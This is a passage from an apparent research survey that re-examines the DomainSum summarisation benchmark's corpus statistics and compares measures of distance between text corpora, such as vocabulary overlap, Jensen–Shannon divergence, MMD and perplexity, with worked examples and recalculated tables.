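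Narayan and colleagues found that 16.75% of unigrams, 54.33% of bigrams, 72.42% of trigrams and 80.37% of four-word sequences in CNN summaries were new, and their *Daily Mail* figures are almost the same. The first three percentages average about 48%, which would make n-gram coverage about 52%. This is close to DomainSum's 55.24%, so the coverage column probably follows its formula.

DomainSum's novelty of 70.24% is much higher than 48% but close to both the figure for trigrams alone and 69%, the average over sequences of two to four words. DomainSum more likely used trigrams alone. If one column averaged lengths one to three and the other averaged lengths two to four, the gap between the two averages would imply that novelty was 76 percentage points higher for four-word sequences than for single words. Narayan and colleagues found a difference of about 64 points. Using trigrams alone would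 also be an easy mistake to make, since Yuan and Zhang write that they "select n = 3" when they mean all lengths up to three. In the worked example, novelty over trigrams alone is 0.50, and adding it to the coverage of 0.70 gives 1.20.

If this is right, novelty scores can be compared across the fifteen DomainSum datasets, provided they were all calculated the same way, but not with scores from other papers that average over sequences of one to three words.

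Yuan and Zhang describe coverage in words as the proportion of the *document's* n-grams that appear in the summary, but their formula divides by the number of n-grams in the summary. Under the verbal definition, the example's coverage would be (6/12 + 3/11 + 2/10)/3 = 0.32 instead of 0.70. Coverage would then mostly reflect compression, because a short summary can contain only a small part of a long document. The published figures must come from the formula. An average CNN/DailyMail summary has 56 trigrams (58 tokens) and an average document has about 770, so the verbal definition could not give an average of 55%.

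The compression column has a similar but milder problem. Yuan and Zhang define compression as the average document length divided by the average summary length, which for *The New York Times* is 991/36, or about 27.5. However, they report 41.38. Presumably they averaged the ratios of individual articles, which gives a higher figure because very short summaries produce very large ratios. Suppose two articles have 600 words each, and their summaries have 20 and 60. The ratios are 30 and 10, which average 20, but dividing the 1,200 article words by the 80 summary words gives only 15. Either calculation is reasonable, but papers that use different ones will report different figures for the same data.

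### Density figures without a common unit

Density is at least as large as fragment coverage, because a fragment's squared length is at least as large as its length. It is at most the number of words in the summary, which it reaches only when the entire summary is one copied passage. These limits show that something is wrong with DomainSum's densities.

The density given for CNN/DailyMail is 83.81. This can't be a number of words, because density can't exceed summary length and the summaries average 57.87 tokens. Yuan and Zhang label the column as a percentage, but then WikiHow's 9.31 would mean a density of 0.093, which is impossible because density can't be lower than coverage, and WikiHow's coverage is 0.36. The topic sets have both problems. Crime's density of 94.20 is too high for summaries of 66 words, while Soccer's 30.65 is too low to be a percentage. Only the publishers' densities,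 which range from 4.21 for *The Washington Post* to 14.50 for Fox, could all be numbers of words.

The oddest comparison is between CNN/DailyMail and the New York *Daily News*. The *Daily News* has far higher n-gram coverage (78.32% against 55.24%) but much lower density (13.80 against 83.81). Summaries that share more trigrams with their documents should usually contain longer copied passages.

A rough estimate of the true densities is possible because copied n-grams and copied fragments are related. A copied fragment of k words contains k unigrams, k − 1 bigrams and so on, down to a single sequence of k words. That makes k(k + 1)/2 sequences in all, and doubling this and subtracting k gives k². So if c₁ is the number of copied unigrams per summary word, c₂ the number of copied bigrams per summary word, and so on, then

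Density ≈ 2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) − c₁

In the example, the document contains six of the summary's unigrams, three of its bigrams, two of its trigrams and one of its four-word sequences. Dividing the total of 12 by the summary's six words gives 2, so density is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, as before. The relation is approximate for real texts because some sequences span two fragments.

For *Daily Mail* summaries, the novelty rates from Narayan and colleagues imply copied shares of about 0.83, 0.46, 0.28 and 0.20 for sequences of one to four words. If the shares keep shrinking at the same rate for longer sequences, they sum to about 2.2 and the density is about 3.7 words. For the *Daily News*, DomainSum's coverage implies that the shares for one to three words alone sum to about 2.35. These would contribute at least 3.7 to the density, and longer sequences must add to that. The *Daily News* therefore probably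 has the higher density, the reverse of what DomainSum's figures suggest.

Dividing all the genre densities by a constant would not correct them. Bringing CNN/DailyMail down to 3.7 means dividing by about 23, which would give WikiHow a density of 0.4, but WikiHow's coverage implies a density of at least about 1.2.

Grusky and colleagues give some evidence against this estimate. They write that CNN/DailyMail has higher coverage and density than every publisher in their data, but they base this on plots of how the summaries are distributed, and where most summaries fall on a plot can differ from the average. Newsroom summaries vary a lot, and a web description that copies a 35-word sentence has a density of 35. A few of these can raise a publisher's average well above its typical summary. Running the original fragment procedure on the released DomainSum files would show whether the estimate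 is right. Until somebody does this, it seems best to use density only to compare publishers.

### Diversity falls as texts get longer

Diversity is meant to detect how varied or repetitive a text's wording is. Yuan and Zhang calculate it separately for documents and summaries:

Diversity = (1/3) · Σ (distinct n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 1, 2, 3

The example document contains "the" three times, so it has 10 distinct words out of 12. Its 11 bigrams and 10 trigrams are all distinct. Its diversity is (10/12 + 11/11 + 10/10)/3, or about 0.94, and the summary's is 1.0. The first term, distinct words divided by all words, is the type–token ratio, a much older measure. Few bigrams or trigrams repeat in a short text, so including their ratios moves the average towards 1 and shrinks the differences between texts. If none repeat, a drop of 30 percentage points in the type–token ratio lowers DomainSum's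 diversity by only 10 points.

The trouble is that longer texts repeat more words whoever writes them. By the end of an article, "the", "of" and the names of the people involved have occurred many times. Heaps' law, also called the Herdan–Heaps law, describes the pattern:

V = K · N^β, with β between 0 and 1

A text of N words, V of them distinct, has a type–token ratio of V/N = K · N^(β − 1), where K and β are constants fitted to the data. The ratio falls as N rises. With β = 0.7, for example, doubling the length of a text would lower the ratio by about 19%.

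DomainSum's five genres offer a simple test of how much this matters:

| Genre set | Mean summary length (tokens) | Summary diversity (%) | Mean document length (tokens) | Document diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.1 | 95.58 | 126.6 | 80.34 |
| Reddit | 28.0 | 91.70 | 483.4 | 78.30 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.9 | 92.91 | 772.5 | 72.53 |
| WikiHow | 62.2 | 85.76 | 582.2 | 74.58 |
| PubMed | 209.5 | 80.50 | 444.0 | 78.86 |

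The shortest summaries are the most diverse and the longest are the least diverse. Across the five genres, the correlation between summary length and summary diversity is −0.88, but it weakens to −0.69 without PubMed. Both figures are based on very few data points. The pattern is more consistent for documents, where ranking the genres from shortest to longest also ranks them from most to least diverse.

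Length could account for nearly the entire gap in diversity between SAMSum's summaries of chats and PubMed's summaries of biomedical papers. This is a simpler explanation than Yuan and Zhang's suggestion that SAMSum's summaries are so diverse because conversation is varied and informal. If we start from SAMSum's diversity and assume that no bigrams or trigrams repeat and that β is 0.7, Heaps' law predicts a diversity of about 82% for summaries as long as PubMed's. The actual figure is 80.50%, though the value of β is only illustrative.

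Length does not explain every difference in diversity, and the differences it leaves unexplained are the useful ones for studying genre. CNN/DailyMail and WikiHow have summaries of similar length, yet their diversity differs by seven points, perhaps because a list of instructions tends to reuse the same verbs and sentence patterns. Reddit's summaries are half as long as CNN/DailyMail's but slightly less diverse.

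### Compression by file size

Some researchers measure diversity with a "compression ratio" that has nothing to do with the lengths of documents and summaries. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts in a set into one file and shrink it with gzip, a common program for compressing files. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so a repetitive file shrinks more. Their formula is

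File compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio means more repetition and therefore less diversity. In DomainSum, higher compression means only that the summaries are short compared with the documents.

Some researchers divide the original file size by the compressed size, and others do the reverse. Shaib and colleagues describe the ratio in prose as compressed size over original size, but their results, which are mostly between 2 and 3, follow the formula. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a study of attempts to make machine-written text seem human, divides the compressed size by the original. Its averages are 0.541 for human texts and 0.587 for machine texts, with higher values meaning more diversity. Under the formula above, they would be about 1.85 and 1.70, so the human average would be the higher one.

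File compression works on a whole collection at once, so it can detect phrases that recur across texts, which DomainSum's diversity measure cannot. If every WikiHow summary began with the same four words, that repetition would not affect DomainSum's diversity score, because no single summary would repeat them.

The compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text, is also sensitive to length. For 500 CNN/DailyMail examples, Shaib and colleagues obtained a ratio of 2.615 for the articles and 2.369 for their first three sentences. When the researchers cut every text for a given example to the length of the shortest one, the ratios became 2.268 and 2.274. The ranking of the language models they tested also changed. StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, had the highest ratio before the cut, but Llama-2 had the highest afterward.

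### Correcting diversity for length

Cutting texts to the same length is the most direct correction. But it discards data, and Shaib and colleagues call it impractical for published comparisons because a new, shorter set of texts would force everyone to recalculate the old scores. In DomainSum, cutting every summary to 23 tokens would leave about the first ninth of a typical PubMed abstract, which is probably unrepresentative of the rest.

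The moving-average type–token ratio uses the entire text by averaging the type–token ratios of every window of a fixed number of words. With a window of six words, the example document has seven windows. The first, "the court fined the club after", has five distinct words out of six, and the other six windows have no repeats, so the average is 0.98. The ordinary type–token ratio was 0.83 for the document and 1.0 for the summary, so most of the difference between them came from length.

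Using a window also causes problems. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring lexical diversity in texts*, tested several corrections on three collections of essays by learners of English. Methods that reduce all texts to a common length removed the dependence on text length, but their results depended on which common length the researcher chose. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, adds that the moving average weights words unequally. With a window of 50 words, the first word of a long text falls in one window, while a word in the middle falls in 50. This matters most for short texts, such as summaries, because many of their words are near the start or end.

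Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, tried a different correction, which penalises texts for missing a target length L:

Penalty-adjusted ratio = distinct words / (N + |N − L|)

They tested the penalty-adjusted ratio on video scripts written by open language models, using each measure to choose the most diverse of ten scripts for each prompt. When the scripts came from OLMo-2-13B, file compression chose a short script 67% of the time, even though they applied it only to the first 128 words. The moving average chose a short script 38% of the time, and the penalty-adjusted ratio with a target of 400 words did so less than 1% of the time.

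The measure still depends on length. For any text shorter than the target, the score is the number of distinct words divided by a constant, L, and longer texts nearly always have more distinct words. Consistent with this, the correlation between score and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with 275 and 0.91 with 400. A target makes sense when somebody has asked for a 400-word script, but there is no obvious target for comparing chat summaries of 23 words with abstracts of 210.

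Ignoring length can undermine efforts to train models to be more diverse. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues examined a method that trains a model to prefer the more diverse of its own stories. Without a control for length, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so the model would partly have learned to write less. They therefore compared only stories within five words of each other in length. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also controls length during training, by penalising stories that depart from the usual length. One reason it gives is that a language model's diversity ratings can't be reliably corrected for length afterwards.

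Other recent studies report length next to diversity, or compare texts at equal lengths. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) treats length as a separate property. Its machine texts averaged 466 words and its human texts 273, but the machine texts still had the higher moving average, 43.0 against 38.5. Length bias can't explain that result, because a plain type–token ratio would have favoured the shorter human texts. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) plots fitted Heaps' law curves, which show how many distinct words a collection contains at each size, and the human vocabulary grew much faster than the machine vocabulary. The two studies used different texts and models, so their results need not conflict, but even with careful corrections for length they give no general answer as to whether human or machine texts are more diverse. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026),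 on detecting machine-written Hindi, still includes the uncorrected ratio, with a warning about texts of very different lengths.

Fitted vocabulary curves look like the best option for DomainSum. Each of the five genres would have its own curve, and readers could compare them at 5,000 or 50,000 words without deciding how long a summary should be. However, each curve would describe a whole collection, so it would also reflect how many subjects the collection covers.

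### Which measures suit other benchmarks

Compression, both kinds of coverage, density and novelty need pairs of texts, one written from the other. They describe the relation between input and output, so they can help detect a change in p(y|x), such as a difference in editors' habits. A difference in the articles could also affect them. *Word Matters* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2024) combines a compression rate with a measure of abstraction to estimate how hard a summarisation dataset is to learn.

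Length and diversity need only a set of texts, so they suit almost any benchmark. *GenTREC* (2025), a test collection for search engines, has documents but no summaries. It compares the vocabulary of its documents with that of an older, human-written collection using three measures: the type–token ratio, a version of that ratio that uses logarithms to reduce the effect of length, and the average number of words before the running type–token ratio falls below a threshold. The human-written documents were more diverse by all three. *CurLL* (2025), a dataset for testing how models learn in stages, measures diversity as the inverse of the file compression ratio on samples of 500,000 texts. Its diversity is 31–36%, compared with 38% for English Wikipedia.

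Measures of copying can work for other tasks when the input and output are in the same language. Novelty could show how much a model changed the wording of Mishra and colleagues' medical exam questions when it rewrote them as clinical notes or online slang. It would be useless for the Arabic–English translations in Gen&Topic, because the output shares hardly any words with the input and novelty would be close to 100% for both news and comments.

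## Comparing two corpora directly: vocabulary, embeddings and likelihood

Two datasets can match in length, compression and diversity even if one is about football and the other about surgery. To detect such a difference, researchers use measures that compute a distance between two whole corpora. These measures are not equally sensitive to genre, style and topic, and a large distance does not always come with a large drop in score.

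### Shared words and word frequencies

The simplest measure is vocabulary overlap. It takes the most frequent words of a source corpus (the training texts) and of a target corpus (the test texts), and gives the share of the target's list that is also on the source's list:

Overlap = |V_source ∩ V_target| / |V_target|

Yuan and Zhang report overlaps of this kind for DomainSum. The word lists need a fixed length, because a bigger corpus would otherwise cover more of any target. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared twelve distances and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words such as "the" and "of".

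Overlap ignores how often each word occurs. Suppose that two corpora contain only the words "court" and "club", in proportions of 90 to 10 in the first and 10 to 90 in the second. Their overlap is 100%. Jensen–Shannon divergence does register the difference. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(w) · log₂(P(w)/M(w))

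The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for corpora with no word in common. In the example it is 0.53.

Once stop words are removed, both measures respond mainly to topic, because grammatical words vary with register and author whatever the subject. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, calculated the divergence this way for several collections. It averaged 0.30 between six subject areas of Wikipedia and 0.32 between five kinds of source that included fiction, telephone conversations and government texts. A change of subject within Wikipedia therefore produced almost as large a divergence as a change of genre, even though the five sources must also differ in topic. Counting only the stop words would probably make the measure more sensitive to register and style.

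### A classifier that tells the corpora apart

Proxy A-distance starts with equal numbers of texts from each corpus. A classifier learns from some of them to recognise which corpus a text belongs to, and ε is the share of the remaining texts that it gets wrong:

Proxy A-distance = 1 − 2ε

A classifier that guesses has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.8, and perfect classification gives 1. Some researchers double these distances. Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017), in *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, also used the classifier's probability that each source text belongs to the target as a measure of how useful that text would be for training.

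The classifier can use differences at any level, even accidental differences in formatting, and it tends to use whichever are easiest to detect. An experimenter can limit which differences it uses by restricting the input, for instance to grammatical words.

The more serious problem is that nearly all real corpora are easy to tell apart. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a classifier on word counts alone to separate twelve pairs of datasets, and its AUROC was at least 0.967 for every pair. It was 0.998 for film-review sentences and Yelp reviews, and also for two inference datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another. Proxy A-distance would therefore be close to its maximum for both pairs. Yet a sentiment model trained on the film reviews gained 0.6 points of accuracy on Yelp, while a model trained on the first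 inference dataset lost 22.6 points on the second.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns each document into a vector, placing documents with similar content close together. The easiest way to compare two corpora is to average the vectors of each and measure the distance between the averages. This fails when the corpora differ in spread but have the same average. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the problem by comparing pairs of documents:

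MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random documents from one corpus, y and y′ are random documents from the other, E is the average over such pairs, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. MMD is large when documents resemble their own corpus more than the other one. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with half of the first corpus at −1 and half at 1, and all of the second corpus at 0. The average embedding is 0 in both corpora, but with k = exp(−(x − y)²/2) the formula gives 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35.

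Embedding distances have no natural unit, so a single distance is hard to interpret on its own. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) therefore compares them with the distances between well-known web corpora. The average embedding within one corpus shifted over the years by about the distance between two different corpora, DCLM and Nemotron, in 2013. The date a text was written can therefore matter as much as the choice of corpus, but DomainSum's levels do not include date.

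### Topics, formats and clusters on the web

The best evidence on what embedding distances capture comes from WebOrganizer, which labels web pages by topic and format (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025, *Organize the Web*). It has 24 topics, such as health and sports, and 24 formats, such as news article, personal blog, tutorial and user review. Format covers a page's style, intent and venue, so it is close to genre.

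Wettig and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B, label a sample of web pages by topic and format, and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. They then ran the classifiers on 200 billion tokens of web text. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers matched its labels 93.5% of the time for topic and 91.8% for format.

To test whether the two labels are redundant, they calculated normalised mutual information:

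NMI(T; F) = 2 · I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) is the entropy of the topic labels, which measures how uncertain a random page's topic is, and H(F) is the same for format. I(T; F) is how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. NMI is 0 if the labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other, and here it was about 0.10. The published category shares give an H(T) of about 4.4 bits and an H(F) of about 3.9, so learning a page's topic removes only about 0.4 of the 3.9 bits of uncertainty about its format.

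In a fully nested collection with five equally common genres, each with five topics of its own, you could always tell a document's genre from its topic, and NMI would be 0.67. NMI would be 0 if genre and topic were perfectly crossed. By this measure, web text is much more crossed than nested, which counts against treating topics as subdivisions of genres.

Some of this independence comes from how Wettig and colleagues defined the labels. They told the labelling model to disregard topic when choosing a format, and they filed cooking recipes under tutorials rather than under a separate "recipe" format, which would have been tied closely to the topic of food. Random labelling errors also lower NMI. Wettig and colleagues sometimes ran out of pages for rare combinations when they sampled as if topic and format were independent. But a corpus this size can still fill many of the cells in a crossed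 benchmark. Tutorials make up 3.6% of it and crime and law 3.1%, so it would contain about 220 million tokens of tutorials on crime and law if the labels were fully independent.

Wettig and colleagues also sorted the same corpus without labels. They embedded each document and used k-means, which groups nearby vectors, to form 24 clusters. The clusters had an NMI of 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format, and using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more than 0.03.

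An embedding distance can miss a change of genre. News reports and forum posts about football may be close together, while football reports and court reports from the same newspaper are far apart. A classifier fine-tuned from the same embedding model identifies formats well, so the text does contain this information, but it has little effect on the original distances. MMD might still detect a small, consistent difference that clustering misses, but if the topics also differ, that difference will probably dominate the result. Matching the two corpora by topic before measuring would help.

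Another option is an embedding designed for style. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used StyleDistance, an embedding model trained to ignore content, on three collections of short stories, which kept genre roughly constant. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a self-publishing website. On the main axis of variation, the *New Yorker* average was more than two standard deviations from the other two, which were 0.08 apart. Li, Zhu and colleagues also calculated MMD on these embeddings to compare human stories with a language model's continuations. The differences in style between the three collections shrank by over 90% in the fully trained model's continuations.

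Style embeddings seem to detect differences that general-purpose embeddings underweight. But the *New Yorker* stories date from 1945 to 2019, so period or typographical conventions may account for part of the gap.

### Perplexity and two kinds of shift

Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on one corpus predicts the other. For a text of N words,

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

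If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Perplexity is not symmetric between two corpora, because a model trained on news may predict chat worse than a model trained on chat predicts news.

A high perplexity can also mean that the target is unpredictable for any model. The simplest language model, which uses only word frequencies, makes this easy to see. If P holds the source's frequencies and Q the target's, the average cost of predicting a target word is

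−Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

In the "court" and "club" example, this comes to about 3.0 bits. The target's own unpredictability, H(Q), accounts for 0.47 of them, and only the rest reflects a difference between the corpora. A fair comparison would therefore subtract the score of a model trained on the target.

Perplexity depends on every word in a text, so it reflects genre, style and topic together. In their work on detecting unfamiliar texts, Arora and colleagues divided the features of a text into semantic features, which help to determine the right label, and background features, which occur equally often with every label. A background shift occurs when a sentiment model moves from film reviews to book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" stay. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, as when a flight-booking system gets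 a request for meal vouchers.

They compared two ways of recognising such texts. The density method fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the familiar texts and flagged new ones with high perplexity. The calibration method flagged texts on which a classifier trained for the task had low confidence. Density had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 background shifts, including 0.979 against 0.662 when the familiar texts were short film-review sentences and the new ones were full-length reviews. Calibration probably does worse on these shifts because a classifier learns to ignore whatever does not affect the label, so a change in the background barely alters its confidence. Calibration had the higher AUROC in both semantic shifts, for example 0.789 against 0.602 on news categories absent from training.

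Whether a shift is background or semantic depends on the task, so the two categories do not correspond to genre and topic. A change in topic is background shift when the task is to judge sentiment, but semantic shift when the task is to sort news by subject. The distinction is hard to apply to summarisation, because there is no fixed set of labels and almost anything in a document may affect its summary.

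Low perplexity does not prove that a text resembles the training data, because repeated words are also easy to predict. Arora and colleagues tested examples to which other researchers had added the phrase "and true is true" five times, and the density method's AUROC was 0.196, far below chance.

### Whether the distances predict performance

Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, on one domain and tested it on others, for 130 combinations in all. They then correlated each distance with the fall in score. These are some of the results for part-of-speech tagging, finding names in text, and sentiment:

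| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD (one of four versions) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Overlap is negative because it measures similarity. No measure was best for every task, and counting words worked about as well as using embeddings.

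A fall in score also depends on how hard the new domain is. Suppose a summariser trained on news scores 30 on news and 20 on Reddit, while one trained on Reddit scores 22 on Reddit. The first model's score falls by 10 points, but training on the wrong domain accounts for only 2 of them. Those 2 points are the transfer loss, which is the score of a model trained on the test domain minus the score of a model trained on another domain, with both scored on the same test set. Calderon and colleagues call this the target drop and found that Jensen–Shannon divergence predicted it better than the raw fall. For fine-tuned sentiment models, the divergence had a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the raw fall.

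For fine-tuned models that summarised Reddit posts on different topics, however, the correlation with transfer loss was only 0.15. For models prompted with four examples, including GPT-4, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.26 across seven tasks. These losses were mostly small, so there was little to predict. Li and colleagues found a clearer pattern for summarisation in *Word Matters*. The gain in performance was roughly linear in the word overlap between domains, but only after accounting for how hard each dataset was to learn.

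More recent tests have also given mixed results. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three open models on real prompts to OpenAI's models, paired with the answers. They compared each fine-tuned model with one trained on prompts from the same period, user group or region as the test prompts. One of their distance measures was MAUVE, which compares how two sets of texts are spread over clusters of embeddings and gives 1 for identical sets.

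| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

User groups were the most similar by MAUVE, but changing user group hurt performance about as much as changing region. Perplexity was close to its value for random splits of the data, perhaps because the models were already familiar with most kinds of prompt from pretraining.

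The comparison between rows is somewhat biased against MAUVE. In the tests across periods, both models learned from overlapping pools of earlier prompts, which would make their answers more alike. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so the models trained on the right user group may have seen near-copies of some test prompts in training. Within the tests across periods, distance and losses both increased with the gap in time.

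Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, pretrained models on different web corpora with the same recipe. All the corpora contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, so plain overlap could not have distinguished them. But on each of ten benchmarks, the corpora whose word frequencies better predicted the benchmark's words, by the formula for "court" and "club", produced more accurate models.

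Web corpora differ in more than word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied which documents they selected from a single corpus. They kept the fifth of its documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks. The number of bits needed to predict those benchmarks' words fell from 11.32 to 10.93, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them rose from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other benchmarks, accuracy went from 42.6% to 43.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs. This is good evidence that matching vocabulary itself matters. However, the models answered by picking the option they gave the highest probability, which favours familiar words, and the result may not hold for models trained further for chat. Word frequencies also failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

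## Which statistics change at each level

From DomainSum's corpus statistics, Yuan and Zhang conclude that genre shifts cause the most dramatic variation, topic shifts the least, and style shifts something in between. They base this on radar charts and do not calculate how much each statistic varies. The averages in their appendix are enough to do so:

| Dataset | Document length (tokens) | Summary length (tokens) | Compression | Coverage (%) | Novelty (%) | Density | Document diversity (%) | Summary diversity (%) |
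|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genre** | | | | | | | | |
| CNN/DailyMail | 772 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 55.2 | 70.2 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 92.9 |
| PubMed | 444 | 209.5 | 2.3 | 27.6 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Reddit | 483 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 88.1 | 13.4 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| SAMSum | 127 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 90.5 | 13.9 | 80.3 | 95.6 |
| WikiHow | 582 | 62.2 | 11.3 | 36.0 | 89.7 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 85.8 |
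| **Style** | | | | | | | | |
| CNN | 971 | 30.9 | 36.9 | 63.4 | 52.1 | 10.8 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Fox News | 654 | 28.7 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 35.1 | 14.5 | 77.8 | 96.8 |
| *Daily News* | 577 | 35.0 | 20.7 | 78.3 | 32.8 | 13.8 | 78.7 | 96.0 |
| *New York Times* | 991 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 12.9 | 75.4 | 95.7 |
| *Washington Post* | 1,069 | 22.9 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 73.5 | 4.2 | 73.1 | 97.1 |
| **Topic** | | | | | | | | |
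| Soccer | 643 | 52.8 | 12.6 | 48.4 | 78.5 | 30.7 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
| Crime | 731 | 66.3 | 12.1 | 58.1 | 67.4 | 94.2 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Family | 870 | 66.6 | 14.1 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 80.3 | 70.8 | 92.0 |
| Media | 797 | 56.8 | 15.6 | 53.2 | 72.1 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 93.2 |
| Law | 796 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 91.9 |

Four of Yuan and Zhang's descriptions do not match these averages. They write that PubMed has the most novel summaries of any genre, but three other genres have higher novelty. Among publishers, the *Post* has the highest summary diversity, not Fox as they write, and Fox has the highest density, not the *Daily News*. Among topics, they write that Family has the highest compression, but Media does.

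### Calculating the spread

The standard deviation measures how far the five averages at a level typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean makes measures with different units comparable:

Relative spread = s / m, where s = √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / 4)

Here xᵢ is the average for one dataset, m is the mean of the five averages, and the sum has one term per dataset. The compression ratios of the five genres have a mean of 10.53 and a standard deviation of 6.58, so their relative spread is 0.63.

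| Measure | Relative spread: genre | Style | Topic | Standard deviation: genre | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 236 | 221 | 85 |
| Summary length | 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 76.6 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Compression | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| Coverage | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 4.4 |
| Novelty | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 8.5 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
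| Density | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 31.4 | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| Document diversity | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Summary diversity | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At first sight, the relative spreads support Yuan and Zhang well. Genre has the largest spread on seven of the eight measures, and topic has the smallest on seven. On six measures, the spread decreases from genre to style to topic. If the measures were independent and every order were equally likely, the chance of six or more showing this order would be less than 1 in 2,000.

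But the eight measures are far from independent. Compression is calculated from the two lengths, diversity tends to fall as texts get longer, and coverage and novelty both measure the same copying. Together, the measures therefore give perhaps three separate pieces of evidence, about length, copying and repetition.

Each level also has only five datasets. By the usual test for comparing two standard deviations, one must then be about 3.1 times the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The test assumes bell-shaped data and randomly chosen datasets, so it is only a rough guide here. By this test, only summary length and summary diversity vary clearly more between genres than between publishers, and only compression and novelty vary clearly more between publishers than between topics. The spread in density is nearly the same between publishers (0.37) as between topics (0.35).

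### Copying varies most between publishers

Novelty is the clearest exception to the hierarchy, because its relative spread is more than three times as large between publishers as between genres. Coverage appears to follow the predicted order only because its spread is divided by the mean.

Suppose summaries in one dataset copy 10% of their n-grams and those in another copy 20%. The mean is 15% and the standard deviation is 7.1 percentage points, so the relative spread is 0.47. If we count new n-grams instead, the percentages are 90% and 80%. The standard deviation is the same but the mean is 85%, so the relative spread is only 0.08, even though the datasets differ by the same amount. When a percentage has an equally natural opposite, comparing standard deviations directly makes more sense.

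Both measures of copying, coverage and novelty, vary most between publishers when measured in percentage points. The standard deviation of coverage is 12.9 points for publishers, 10.8 for genres and 4.4 for topics. For novelty, the figures are 17.6, 8.5 and 4.9, in the same order. The difference between the publisher and genre figures for coverage is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support ranking genre first.

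Relative spread is still the better choice for lengths and compression. Raising compression from 2 to 4 halves the summary of a given article, and so does raising it from 20 to 40, although the second change is ten times as large in absolute terms. The publishers' larger standard deviation for compression, 14.3 against 6.6, mostly reflects their much shorter summaries.

### One news dataset accounts for most of the genre spread in copying

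Yuan and Zhang identify density and coverage as the measures that vary most across genres. CNN/DailyMail is far from the other four genres on both measures, while those four are fairly similar to one another.

The standard deviation is based on squared distances from the mean, and one of five values can contribute at most 80% of their total, which happens when the other four are identical. CNN/DailyMail contributes 79% for density and 73% for coverage. Without it, the relative spread of density between genres falls from 1.12 to 0.30, which is less than the spread between publishers or topics. The relative spread of coverage falls from 0.29 to 0.11.

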